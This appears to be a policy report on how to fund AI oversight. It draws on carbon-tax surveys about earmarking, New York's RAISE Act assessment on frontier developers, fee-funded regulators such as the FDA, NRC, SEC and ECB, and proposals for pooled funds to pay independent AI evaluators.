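The first number in the exponent measures dislike of any change from the present tax, and the second measures dislike of paying more. The formula predicts 17 percent support for an increase of NOK 1, rising only to 30 percent as the increase approaches zero. If the revenue is reserved for the environment, the model implies about 63 percent support for a tiny increase. Most AI levies large enough to pay for oversight would be tiny compared with the industry's sales, but their small size alone may not make voters accept them.

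Earmarking also raised support in other surveys. Sælen and Kallbekken cite a 2007 poll of 22,000 people in 21 countries, in which support for higher energy taxes rose from 50 to 77 percent if the money went to energy efficiency or cleaner fuels. They add that many such studies compare only a tax with an earmark and one without, so they cannot show whether another use of the money would have been as popular. Governments have noticed the appeal of earmarks. In July 2010, 200 of the 626 environmental taxes in an international database were wholly or partly earmarked.

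### Rebates, tax cuts and general revenue

A much larger survey, *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024), asked 40,680 people in 20 countries whether they would support a national carbon tax under each of several uses of the revenue. The figures are for respondents who had watched none of the study's explanatory videos.

| Use of carbon tax revenue | 12 high-income countries | 8 middle-income countries | United States |
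|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental infrastructure | 63 percent | 75 percent | 58 percent |
| Subsidies for low-carbon technology | 63 percent | 73 percent | 56 percent |
| Cuts in personal income tax | 57 percent | 69 percent | 49 percent |
| Cash for the poorest households | 54 percent | 73 percent | 47 percent |
| A smaller public deficit | 48 percent | 63 percent | 49 percent |
| Equal cash payments to all households | 38 percent | 61 percent | 38 percent |
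| Cuts in corporate income tax | 37 percent | 58 percent | 31 percent |
| Unspecified (a tax on fossil fuels) | 36 percent | 48 percent | 36 percent |

How much earmarking seems to help depends on the alternative. In the high-income countries, environmental infrastructure leads an unspecified use by 27 points but leads deficit reduction, the listed option closest to pooling, by only 15. In the United States, its lead over deficit reduction is 9 points. A finance minister might therefore close much of the gap by telling voters what pooled money would do. But naming a use isn't enough, since equal payments to every household did hardly better than an unspecified use.

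The fossil fuel question was also the only one that named a price per ton of carbon dioxide. About a third of respondents neither supported nor opposed a typical policy, so these shares could change a lot during a campaign.

Cash payments did better in a later experiment by Bulut and Samuel, *Public support for carbon taxes varies across countries*, in which 4,664 people in China, Germany, India and Britain each rated three carbon tax proposals from −5 to +5. The researchers randomly varied the tax level, the use of the revenue, and what they told people about costs, effects on emissions and other countries' plans. In Germany and China, equal payments to everyone raised support most. Indians preferred payments to poor and badly affected households, and the British preferred spending on welfare. Reserving the money for climate adaptation raised support by only 0.08 points across the four countries,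 which could be due to chance.

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Adaptation means coping with climate damage, for example by building flood defences, whereas the popular earmarks in the 20-country survey were for cutting emissions. People may like an earmark more when it addresses the cause of the problem. If so, an earmark for AI inspections would win support more easily than one for a fund that compensates victims of AI accidents.

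Rebates have had mixed effects on public support for carbon taxes. Critics of British Columbia's 2008 carbon tax grew quieter once residents received income tax rebates and emissions fell, according to *Global carbon tax may be more feasible than previously thought* (2019), a press release from the Norwegian climate institute CICERO. Canada's national scheme paid cash to households from 2019 but did not win broad support, according to Bulut and Samuel. Both governments ended their consumer carbon charges in 2025.

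A 2024 meta-analysis by Mohammadzadeh Valencia and colleagues found that distributing revenue makes carbon pricing more acceptable, according to *Revenue distribution increases public acceptance of carbon pricing*, a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The institute wants more reliable surveys, especially from poorer countries. *What makes carbon pricing policies acceptable to the public?* (Unterguggenberger, Dreoni and Klenert, 2026) reviews 23 papers with about 60,000 participants in 17 countries, and more than half of that research concerned the use of revenue. With this much evidence pooled, the importance of revenue use is unlikely to be a quirk of one survey, but respondents in nearly all the surveys don't pay the tax they approve, a weakness that pooling cannot correct.

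### Why people like earmarks

Sælen and Kallbekken tested three explanations for why people might prefer an earmarked tax: they expect to gain from the earmarked spending, they distrust the government with unrestricted money, or they doubt that a tax does any good unless it pays for a remedy.

The evidence best supported the third explanation. Economists expect a fuel tax to reduce pollution whatever happens to the revenue, because people drive less when fuel costs more. But 80 percent of respondents said that earmarking revenue for environmental measures was crucial for fuel taxes to have an environmental effect, and they favoured that earmark more strongly than other respondents did. To check whether respondents just cared more about the environment than about poverty, the researchers looked at 258 people who worried about low-income households and not at all about the environmental effects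 of driving. Even they gave the environmental earmark 1.7 times as much weight as the one for low incomes.

Self-interest mattered too, since people who expected to benefit from a use of the money were keener on reserving it for that use.

Respondents who distrusted the government liked both earmarks significantly less than others did. If people wanted an earmark mainly to stop waste, this group should have supported it most. People who think the government wastes money may also doubt its promise to spend the revenue on buses. Norway may be unusual in this respect. *The demand for earmarking* (Kallbekken and Aasen, 2010) found that Norwegian focus groups showed less resistance to taxes, and apparently more trust in government, than similar groups elsewhere.

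Laboratory votes support the idea that many people don't see how a tax alone can help. If a purchase in an artificial market earns the buyer $3 and costs the other participants $5 in total, a tax that prevents it leaves the group $2 better off, even before anyone spends the revenue. Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry (2011), in *Do you not like Pigou, or do you not understand him?*, let participants vote on taxes in a market of this kind, and many resisted them. (The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such harms.) In an earlier version of the study, which Sælen and Kallbekken summarise, only 23 percent of participants correctly answered afterwards that the tax would make the group better off. Among those who had received an explanation, 51 percent did.

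Returning the revenue to a narrower group seemed to raise support for the tax. As with earmarking, participants could see where the money went, but they received it as cash and did not have to trust an agency to do useful work with it.

Participants also preferred a "fee" to an identical "tax". *Prices vs. Quantities from a Citizen's Perspective* (Funke, Konc and colleagues, 2026) shows that names and designs matter outside the laboratory too. In its survey experiment with 13,665 people in seven European countries, carbon pricing met less opposition as "emissions trading" than as "carbon taxation" in every country except Germany. A government might gain some support for an AI levy by calling it a "safety contribution", even without earmarking the revenue.

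Voters who want a tax to help remedy the harm it targets can easily see why a levy on AI companies should pay for inspecting AI. But few would expect to gain personally from inspections, which probably reduces support for earmarking the revenue for oversight. Earmarking it for retraining may be more popular, because retraining also addresses a harm from AI and more voters could expect to benefit from it.

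Warnings about AI may raise support for the levy less than its advocates expect. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues showed some respondents a video about the damage from climate change in their own country. The video made them more willing to donate money and sign a petition but barely changed their views on public policy. Another video, which explained how three climate policies worked and who would gain or lose from them, raised support for those policies. By analogy, a government would win more support for the levy by explaining what inspectors look for in a model, and what happens when they find it, than by describing a catastrophe.

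Combining a tax with something popular does not always make it acceptable. Charles Goetz argued that voters might accept a tax and a programme together that they would reject separately. Andreassen, Kallbekken and Rosendahl (2023), in *Can Policy Packaging Help Overcome Pigouvian Tax Aversion?*, ran an online laboratory experiment in which support for a tax combined with a subsidy equalled the simple average of support for the two. For example, if 40 percent of people would accept a tax and 70 percent a subsidy, 55 percent would accept both. On that pattern, adding a popular programme can win majority support for an unpopular tax, but a package cannot win a majority if most people oppose each part. The comparison with earmarking is loose, because the tax and the subsidy were two ways to discourage the same purchases, and the tax was not meant to fund an agency.

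### Taxing someone else

People judge a tax differently when someone else pays it. Respondents in the 20-country survey tended to support financing green infrastructure through higher taxes on the wealthiest and to reject higher sales taxes. In surveys by Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025, *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*), 69 percent of Americans and 84 percent of Europeans who had an opinion supported a global tax on millionaires.

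A tax on a few AI companies would probably be popular for the same reason, whatever the government did with the revenue, so earmarking has less room to raise support. If 75 percent of voters already support the tax, earmarking can add at most 25 points, and the tax has a majority without it. The Norwegian result, in which earmarking raised support for a proposal from a minority to a narrow majority, is therefore a poor guide to an AI levy.

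Voters who don't expect to pay also have little reason to think hard about the question. Their support may weaken once opponents argue that companies will raise prices. In Bulut and Samuel's experiment, telling people what a carbon tax would cost an average household reduced support about twice as much as equal cash payments raised it. An AI levy of 0.25 percent would add at most 5 cents to a $20 subscription if the provider passed on all of it, so its supporters should want voters to know the actual cost. Opponents could still argue that any new tax will grow.

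A poll that asks only whether AI companies should pay more tax provides no evidence about earmarking. A useful poll would randomly give each respondent one version of the same levy, with the money going to the general budget, to displaced workers, to a national regulator or to an international agency. Each group would have to be large, because a gap between two versions could be due to chance if it is smaller than about 4 points with 1,000 people per group, or about 11 points with 167.

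The smaller figure is roughly the number of respondents per country and version in the survey behind CICERO's 2019 release. Carattini, Kallbekken and Orlov tested six versions of a global carbon tax on about 5,000 people in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and South Africa. According to Fabre and colleagues' summary, support was above 80 percent for every version in India, between 50 and 65 percent in Australia, Britain and South Africa, and between 43 and 59 percent in the United States. The wide American range suggests that the use of the money mattered, but the samples are too small to rank similar versions reliably.

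### Money that leaves the country

With an earmark for international oversight, voters would have to accept sending their country's tax revenue abroad. Most carbon tax surveys don't cover that case. Carattini and his colleagues asked people whether they would support a tax in their own country if all other countries adopted one too. In some versions of the tax, the revenue stayed in the country. CICERO's release recommends a system in which countries agree on a tax rate but keep control of the revenue.

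Fabre and colleagues tested a much more demanding scheme, in which companies worldwide would buy a limited number of emission permits and the proceeds would give every adult on Earth the same basic income. The typical American or European would lose money, and the researchers told respondents so. In the survey of 8,000 people, 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of people in France, Germany, Spain and Britain supported the scheme.

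The researchers tested whether people's stated support was sincere. In a list experiment, they asked some respondents how many of several policies they supported, and gave others the same list with the global scheme added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates support for the scheme without anyone having to state an opinion on it. This method gave 62 percent across both surveys, compared with 65 percent when people were asked directly, a difference small enough to be chance. When respondents were instead asked to sign a petition whose results would go to the head of state's office, support fell by 7 points in Europe and hardly changed in the United States.

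These results are good evidence that voters in rich countries will sometimes let their tax revenue be spent abroad. AI oversight would also cost far less than a worldwide basic income. But people liked the scheme largely because it was international and would benefit the environment, and those who accept a sacrifice for the climate may not accept one for software inspection.

People may also want to attach conditions. In the same surveys, 62 percent of respondents wanted their country to give more foreign aid, but only 17 percent wanted an increase without conditions. Among those who set conditions, 73 percent wanted to be sure the aid reached people in need, and 48 percent wanted other rich countries to give more too. Distrust didn't explain support for earmarking in Norway, but in these surveys it did affect what people would agree to. Public accounts and outside audits might therefore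 improve an AI agency's reputation as much as the earmark itself.

Respondents who were asked how much of a global wealth tax should go to poor countries chose about a third on average. An AI levy would fit those preferences if it gave a fixed share to international oversight and let the collecting country keep the rest.

It is less clear how voters react to other countries' choices. Bulut and Samuel expected people to favour a carbon tax more if other large economies adopted one, but this happened only in Germany. In China, support fell when respondents heard that the European Union, the United States and India would join. In Fabre (2025), *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, support for international policies declined only slightly as fewer countries took part. This is encouraging for a coalition that begins without the United States and China, at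 least as regards its own voters. Fabre also found that information raised support among people who came to see the policies as likely, so a levy that a few countries had already adopted might become more popular in others.

### Companies and finance ministries

Surveys take place without an opposing campaign. Fabre and colleagues tried to imitate one by showing some Americans three arguments for the global scheme and six against it, and support fell by 11 points. Merely asking people to write down advantages and disadvantages lowered support by 7 points. About half of Americans still backed the scheme, but a levy that started with 55 percent support could lose its majority after a similar drop.

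A paid campaign can weaken support for an earmarked tax. In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 29, which would have added a dollar to the tax on a pack of cigarettes, mainly for cancer research. Polls in March put support at about two-thirds. Opponents, financed mostly by tobacco companies, then spent about $47 million, and the measure lost by less than one percentage point. Their advertisements attacked the earmark, warning that the tax would create a new bureaucracy and that some of the money could leave California.

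An earmark for an international AI agency would be open to the same attack, and the claim that money was leaving the country would be true. An AI company could say that it supports safety and objects only to foreign officials spending American taxes, so it wouldn't need to defend unsafe models.

In 2016 Californians voted 64 to 36 percent for a $2 rise in the cigarette tax, with most of the revenue going to the state's health programme for people on low incomes. Tobacco companies had spent about $70 million opposing it, arguing in advertisements that the money would enrich health insurers. The two votes differed in many ways, including turnout, but a large health programme also has more beneficiaries and allies than a research fund, and an AI inspectorate looks more like the research fund in this respect.

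Companies may prefer earmarking because a levy tied to a modest agency may seem less likely to grow than a tax that feeds the general budget. They may also want competent inspectors who can approve models quickly. But a company that expects inspections to delay its products would both pay the levy and face delays from the agency it funds. Public opinion surveys can't show which of these interests would prevail within a company.

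Finance ministries object for different reasons. An earmark takes money out of their control, and they may keep trying to recover it after the earmark passes. Ghana reserves 2.5 percentage points of value-added tax for its national health insurance, but the scheme repeatedly received the money late. A 2017 law then capped the total going to all earmarked funds at 25 percent of tax revenue. The ministry that transfers the money can therefore remain opposed to an earmark that voters support and parliament has passed. Even a popular law earmarking an AI levy collected by national treasuries would need a payment date and a penalty for missing it.

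### From public support to a treaty

A treaty needs the consent of governments, which public opinion only partly influences. Even overwhelming support elsewhere can't make up for a refusal by the country where the frontier AI companies are based. In the United States, a formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one that most Americans support.

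Most people might also support an AI levy without changing their vote because of it. The companies that pay it would care a great deal and would tell legislators. Fabre and colleagues tested for electoral effects by describing two imaginary candidates and adding the global climate scheme to the progressive one's platform. The addition gained the candidate 11 points in France but made no clear difference in the United States, Germany, Britain or Spain. A legislator could conclude that backing an international levy is safe, but also that ignoring it loses no votes.

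The same researchers offer several hypotheses for why popular global policies rarely reach the political agenda. Policymakers may not know how popular the policies are, or may assume that a key foreign country would refuse. National media and elections keep attention on domestic issues, many people have never heard of a specific proposal, and wealthy people with influence may prefer to keep it that way. In PIK's *Encouraging findings on public acceptance of global climate policy*, Fabre calls the role of interest groups unclear.

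If the main obstacle to an AI levy is that governments don't know their voters would accept it, a good poll could help by showing them. It would help much less if governments want to protect their leading companies or keep foreign inspectors away from systems with military uses, and no use of the revenue would answer those objections.

Earmarking may make agreement between states harder. Carattini argues, in CICERO's release, that harmonised carbon taxes are the most feasible global option because countries don't have to agree on how to use the revenue. An international earmark would require them to agree on this, and Bulut and Samuel found that the most popular use varied from country to country. A treaty could instead fix what each member owes the agency and let each one decide how to raise it. A government whose voters like earmarks could reserve part of a national AI levy for its contribution,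 while another could pay from general revenue.

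## Regulators paid for by the firms they regulate

Many national regulators get their money from the firms they oversee, and New York will start funding AI oversight this way in January 2027. Unlike the carbon tax surveys, these regulators can provide evidence on how industry funding works in practice and whether it makes a regulator lenient toward the firms that pay.

### New York's charge on frontier developers

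New York's RAISE Act covers companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

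Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, charges these developers pro rata shares of the full cost of administering the law. The income from this cost-recovery assessment therefore depends on how much the state spends, not on how well the AI industry does.

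The main sanction is the ban on operating, but New York might hesitate to impose it over an unpaid bill when millions of its residents use the model. After a hearing, the office can also charge a developer that pays late an amount equal to the assessments it owes. The penalty for a missing or false disclosure is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies.

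The act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, and it sets no cap on them. With so few payers, the choice of basis matters a great deal. Suppose the office costs $15 million a year and three developers qualify. One is a conglomerate with revenue of $260 billion, of which $20 billion comes from AI. The other two sell only AI and have revenue of $36 billion and $4 billion.

| Basis for the shares | Conglomerate | Larger AI company | Smaller AI company |
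|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total revenue | $13 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
| AI revenue | $5 million | $9 million | $1 million |

Total revenue would be the easiest levy basis to check, since the state already needs that figure to decide which developers count as large. However, it would make a conglomerate pay for AI oversight according to how much it earns from advertising or retail. AI revenue fits the purpose better, but it gives the conglomerate a reason to book its AI sales under another heading.

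DFS has dealt with similar problems before. Under New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Billing and assessment process*, DFS sends each bank four quarterly bills based on the department's estimated budget, then a fifth that corrects for actual spending. In 2022, the state budget gave DFS the power to charge cryptocurrency companies, and the department proposed billing them on the same schedule, with amounts scaled to company size, as Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reported. According to CryptoSlate, the rule measures size by the value of the currency a company holds for customers and by its number of New York transactions. A comparable rule for AI might count a developer's New York users and the frontier models it has in service.

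A budget table from PEF, a union of state employees, puts the crypto charge at about $15 million a year, less than a third of Curl's lowest estimate for an international agency that enforces standards.

DIGIT, New York's AI office, may cost much less than that at first. Kaitlin Asrow described it to legislators as a stand-alone office supported by DFS, without giving an amount (Asrow 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director, only on 21 September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to complete it.

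Developers may not pay for everything New York does to oversee them. In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The state also launched a research centre where more than 80 scientists will test advanced AI systems on the computers of a $500 million public-private project, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The assessment covers the cost of administering the act's obligations, which don't include state testing. The companies will probably pay for the office that reads their reports, while the testing, which is likely to be more expensive, depends on other funding.

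Industry funding also leaves the office exposed to politics. DFS's spending still appears in the annual state budget. Adrienne Harris, then the superintendent, told legislators that the state re-appropriates some of the department's assessment revenue to other bodies. AI developers could object if the state did the same with their payments, because the act ties those payments to its own costs. Federal action is a bigger threat. In December 2025, President Trump announced a task force to challenge state AI laws. If a court struck down the duty to register and pay, or Congress overrode it, the office would lose both its work and its income.

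### American fees that Congress controls

Older regulators divide control over the money in different ways.

| Regulator | Who pays | Approximate amount | Who decides the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor operators and other licensees | Just over $800 million of a $944 million budget in fiscal 2024 | Congress, every year |
| US Food and Drug Administration, human drugs | Drug companies | Two-thirds of the programme's budget | Congress, after the agency and the industry negotiate every five years |
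| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Stock exchanges and brokers, who pass the cost on to investors | $2.1 billion in fiscal 2025, the whole budget | Congress, every year |
| European Commission, large online platforms | The platforms | €45 million for 2024 | The Commission |
| European Central Bank, banking supervision | The banks | €680 million for 2024 | The bank itself |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the design closest to New York's. Congress approves the commission's budget, and the commission then sets fees to recover nearly all of it. Some are hourly charges for particular reviews, and the rest are annual charges, which come to a little over $5 million for each operating reactor.

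Utilities closed about a dozen reactors between 2013 and 2022, which left fewer to cover the regulator's costs. A 2019 law therefore capped the annual charge per reactor at roughly its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. If some of New York's developers leave the state or fall below the revenue threshold, no such cap protects the rest.

The law also exempts some activities from cost recovery, including assistance to other countries, because licensees have no special reason to pay for them. Taxpayers fund these activities instead. A legislature that applied this principle would see international AI oversight in much the same way, and frontier companies could cite the nuclear precedent against a levy.

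A president can use fees to hurry a regulator. In May 2025, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can recover, so the commission would lose money on reviews that run late. A similar cap in an AI treaty would penalise the agency for spending longer on a model that worried its inspectors.

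Congress has protected general funding for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more carefully. A company that applied for approval of a new drug with clinical data in fiscal 2026 paid about $4.7 million. But the FDA may collect these fees only if its general appropriation is at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation, and it must also keep up its own spending on drug review. This rule is meant to prevent the crowding out that the lottery studies found. It also gives drug companies a reason to lobby for public funding of their regulator, because if Congress cut the general appropriation below the minimum, the agency would lose the fees as well and the companies would face long delays.

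The minimum for public funding is low, because the FDA has grown so much since 1997. It stops Congress from withdrawing public money altogether, but it doesn't stop industry's share from rising. A similar minimum for members' spending on their national AI safety institutes would need to rise faster than inflation to be of much use in such a young field.

The drug fees also expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the present term ends in September 2027. In 2022 Congress renewed them on the last day. Unlike in the simple model of a sunset clause, a well-organised industry wants the renewal, because the queue for approval would lengthen without it. AI companies would push for renewal in the same way only if they needed the agency's approval to sell their products. If inspections only delayed them, they could let the levy lapse by doing nothing.

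A dedicated fee can have little effect on how much a regulator can spend, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows. Its transaction fees go to the Treasury, where they offset the money that Congress appropriates. The trade publication A-Team Insight notes that it is the appropriation that affects how many examiners the SEC can employ. The commission adjusts the rate so that the fees match its budget. On 14 May 2025 it cut the rate from $27.80 per million dollars of trades to zero because heavy trading had already brought in enough. A fixed-rate levy would have produced a surplus instead.

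### European charges on platforms and banks

The European Union bills companies across borders, much as the European Coal and Steel Community did with its levy on producers. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It estimates the cost of this supervision and divides it among the companies mainly by number of users, with each company's fee capped at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

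Profits therefore strongly affect the bills. Meta's net income for 2022 was $23.2 billion, which gives a maximum of $11.6 million, and the Commission's first charge was about €11 million. A platform that made a loss paid nothing, however many users it had, and the profitable companies covered its share. Meta complained about this, and its complaint had some merit.

An income cap would work even worse for AI. A frontier developer that spends more on computing than it earns from customers would be exempt, and its rivals would pay for inspecting its models out of their advertising profits. Compute or revenue would be a better basis for a cap, since a company can't reduce either to zero by investing heavily.

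Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for both. The court found that the Commission should have set out its method of counting users in a delegated act, a more formal kind of regulation that the European Parliament and member governments can veto, rather than in the individual fee decisions. It did not object to the principle of charging platforms. The court kept the fees in force for up to twelve months after the judgment became final, so the Commission did not have to refund them at once. The Commission called the defect purely procedural and said it would adopt the method in a delegated act, then issue new decisions.

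New York could face a similar challenge if it billed developers using a formula it had not put into a regulation. A treaty would be safest if its text set the basis for each payer's share and left only the numbers to the agency. Otherwise, companies with large legal departments will look for gaps to challenge in court, and one successful case can affect every payer's bill.

The European Central Bank (ECB) charges the banks it supervises according to a published formula. Each bank pays a small minimum fee plus a variable amount based equally on its total assets and its risk exposure. A bank that makes a loss still has to pay. The ECB sets its supervisory budget without needing a parliamentary vote, and since 2020 it has billed banks for its actual spending instead of an estimate.

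The ECB is about as independent as a fee-funded regulator gets, but its independence depends on two unusual advantages. EU treaties protect it, and banks can't operate in the euro area without a licence. An AI agency would have neither advantage at first. It could more easily copy the ECB's practice of weighting fees by risk. If two AI companies had equal revenue, the one that trained systems with more dangerous capabilities could owe more, although the agency would then have a financial interest in finding danger. The ECB mostly avoids this problem because a higher risk score changes a bank's share of the fees without changing the total.

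### The consumer bureau's protected income

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had one of the best-protected incomes of any American regulator. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, without an annual vote. The director could request any amount up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Lenders' trade groups argued that this violated the constitutional rule that Congress must appropriate public money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two.

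The protection lasted fourteen more months, until Congress lowered the ceiling from 12 to 6.5 percent in a July 2025 budget law. This cut the maximum for that year from $823 million to about $446 million. Republicans used budget reconciliation, the procedure that Faivre and Cen recommend for passing an AI tax with a simple majority. They had first tried to reduce the ceiling to zero, but the Senate's reconciliation rules prevented this.

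By then the bureau's own leadership had done more damage than the cut. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work and informed the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Later that year the administration argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and the Federal Reserve had none. A federal judge rejected this argument on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The bureau is still legally entitled to income outside the annual budget, but the cap is a little over half what it was.

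Its funding survived unfriendly Congresses for more than a decade, including the two years from 2017 when Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. This fits the earlier calculation about permanent earmarks in countries where several bodies must agree. An AI treaty might guard against a director who leaves the money unclaimed by requiring automatic quarterly payments to the agency and letting members sue if the director refused to spend the money on inspections.

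### Does industry money buy leniency?

Critics of fee funding usually argue that regulators will not want to hurt the companies that pay their salaries. Defenders reply that a compulsory fee gives a company no power over its regulator, because a bank can't withhold the fee after a bad inspection or decide how much it will be. They see a greater danger in a legislature cutting an agency's appropriation after a donor complains than in a fee that is due every quarter regardless of what inspectors find.

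The defenders are right only if the company can't take its fee elsewhere. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks could choose between several regulators, which all depended on fees from the institutions they supervised. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved from another federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being easier. That office received more than a tenth of its income from one institution, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office two years later.

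*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a natural experiment to compare the leniency of federal and state bank supervisors, who inspect many American banks in turn on a fixed timetable. The federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as the state supervisors. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the states' concern for their local economies and partly to their thinner resources. State supervisors are usually funded by fees from the banks they license, so the gap is also consistent with regulatory capture, but the paper found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient to improve their own job prospects.

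Kisin and Manela studied the fees more directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. Bank fee schedules have points where the rate changes abruptly, and comparing banks on either side separates the effect of the fee from that of size. They found that regulators were more lenient with banks that paid them more in fees. These banks, too, could change regulators, so the result is weaker evidence about a fee that a company can't escape.

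A frontier developer can't easily escape New York's charge, which applies to models that operate in the state regardless of where the developer is based. An international levy would be easier to escape. A country outside the treaty, or a rival organisation with gentler inspections, could attract companies as the Office of Thrift Supervision attracted Countrywide. Members could limit this by basing the levy on sales in their own markets rather than on where a company trains its models.

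Drug regulation provides the best evidence on speed. Approval times fell sharply after the FDA began to charge fees in 1992. Carpenter and colleagues, in *Approval Times For New Drugs* (2003), found that reviews became about three months shorter for every 100 extra staff, whether fees or taxes paid for them. So an AI agency funded from general budgets could be as quick as one funded by an earmarked levy, if governments gave it as many staff.

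Industry gains influence through the conditions attached to the money. The FDA negotiates performance goals with drug companies every five years, including deadlines for most reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the problem lies more with the deadlines than with the fees, but the companies got the deadlines in return for the fees.

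Faster approval also saves lives when the drugs work. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from quicker reviews and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the agency later withdrew. The balance might be different for AI. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but copies of a dangerous model may be impossible to recall once its developer has published the weights.

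New York's record partly supports the defenders. Asrow told legislators that in her four years as head of research and innovation, DFS tripled the staff who regulate virtual currency and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. During the same period, crypto companies became liable for the cost of their supervision. She was praising her own department, and nobody knows what it would have done if taxes had funded it, but paying for the regulator evidently didn't protect these companies from fines.

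Together, the studies give little reason to think that a compulsory fee alone makes a regulator lenient. Leniency becomes a risk when companies can leave or when they help write the terms on which the fee is renewed, and large payers increase the risk in both cases.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

The danger is greater when a company hires its own inspector. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where the law required an annual pollution audit. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent did.

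For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. But it shows that auditors from the same industry will report more truthfully under different rules, even though they are still inspecting companies.

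AI companies still mostly choose their own evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which outside testing happens when a frontier company invites it or pays for it, and the company controls the terms. The paper compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that wanted a top rating for a package of risky mortgages could go from one agency to the next until it got one. California's law of September 2026 sets out how an organisation can qualify as an independent verifier, but doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

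Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund. Companies would pay an evaluation fee in advance, scaled to how much work their systems required. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign an evaluator to each system and pay for the work. A public body would approve the budget and the fees. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or without the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement.

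The detailed rules address less obvious ways to buy a result. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, with no bonus for finding more failures. Part of the fund would be reserved for retesting and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block that spending. Bids would be judged on technical quality before price, so that a cheap, superficial test wouldn't win.

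Their main model is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The law requires the companies to fund the board, and the SEC approves its budget. This arrangement protects the board from the companies better than from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, as part of the same budget legislation that cut the consumer bureau's income. The proposal failed only because it broke the Senate's reconciliation rules.

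A single fund would also make every evaluator dependent on one customer. A government that wanted its national champion to pass could pressure the administrator to quietly stop giving work to the strictest testers. The proposal includes rotation and published rules for assigning work, which would make this harder to hide. An international fund could also give several countries seats on the committee that assigns the work. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would gain from compulsory funding, but evidence from Gujarat supports their argument about who should choose the evaluators.

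Under an earlier proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), companies would voluntarily pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. With capital spending of between $19 billion and $100 billion, each leading company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, which the paper compares with what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the founding members and provide the first money.

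The percentage happens to match the cap on Europe's platform fee, but capital spending is a much better base than profit for this industry. A developer that invested $100 billion and made a loss would owe the fund $50 million, but would owe nothing under the European formula. The fund's income would still rise and fall with investment, as it would under a fixed-rate levy.

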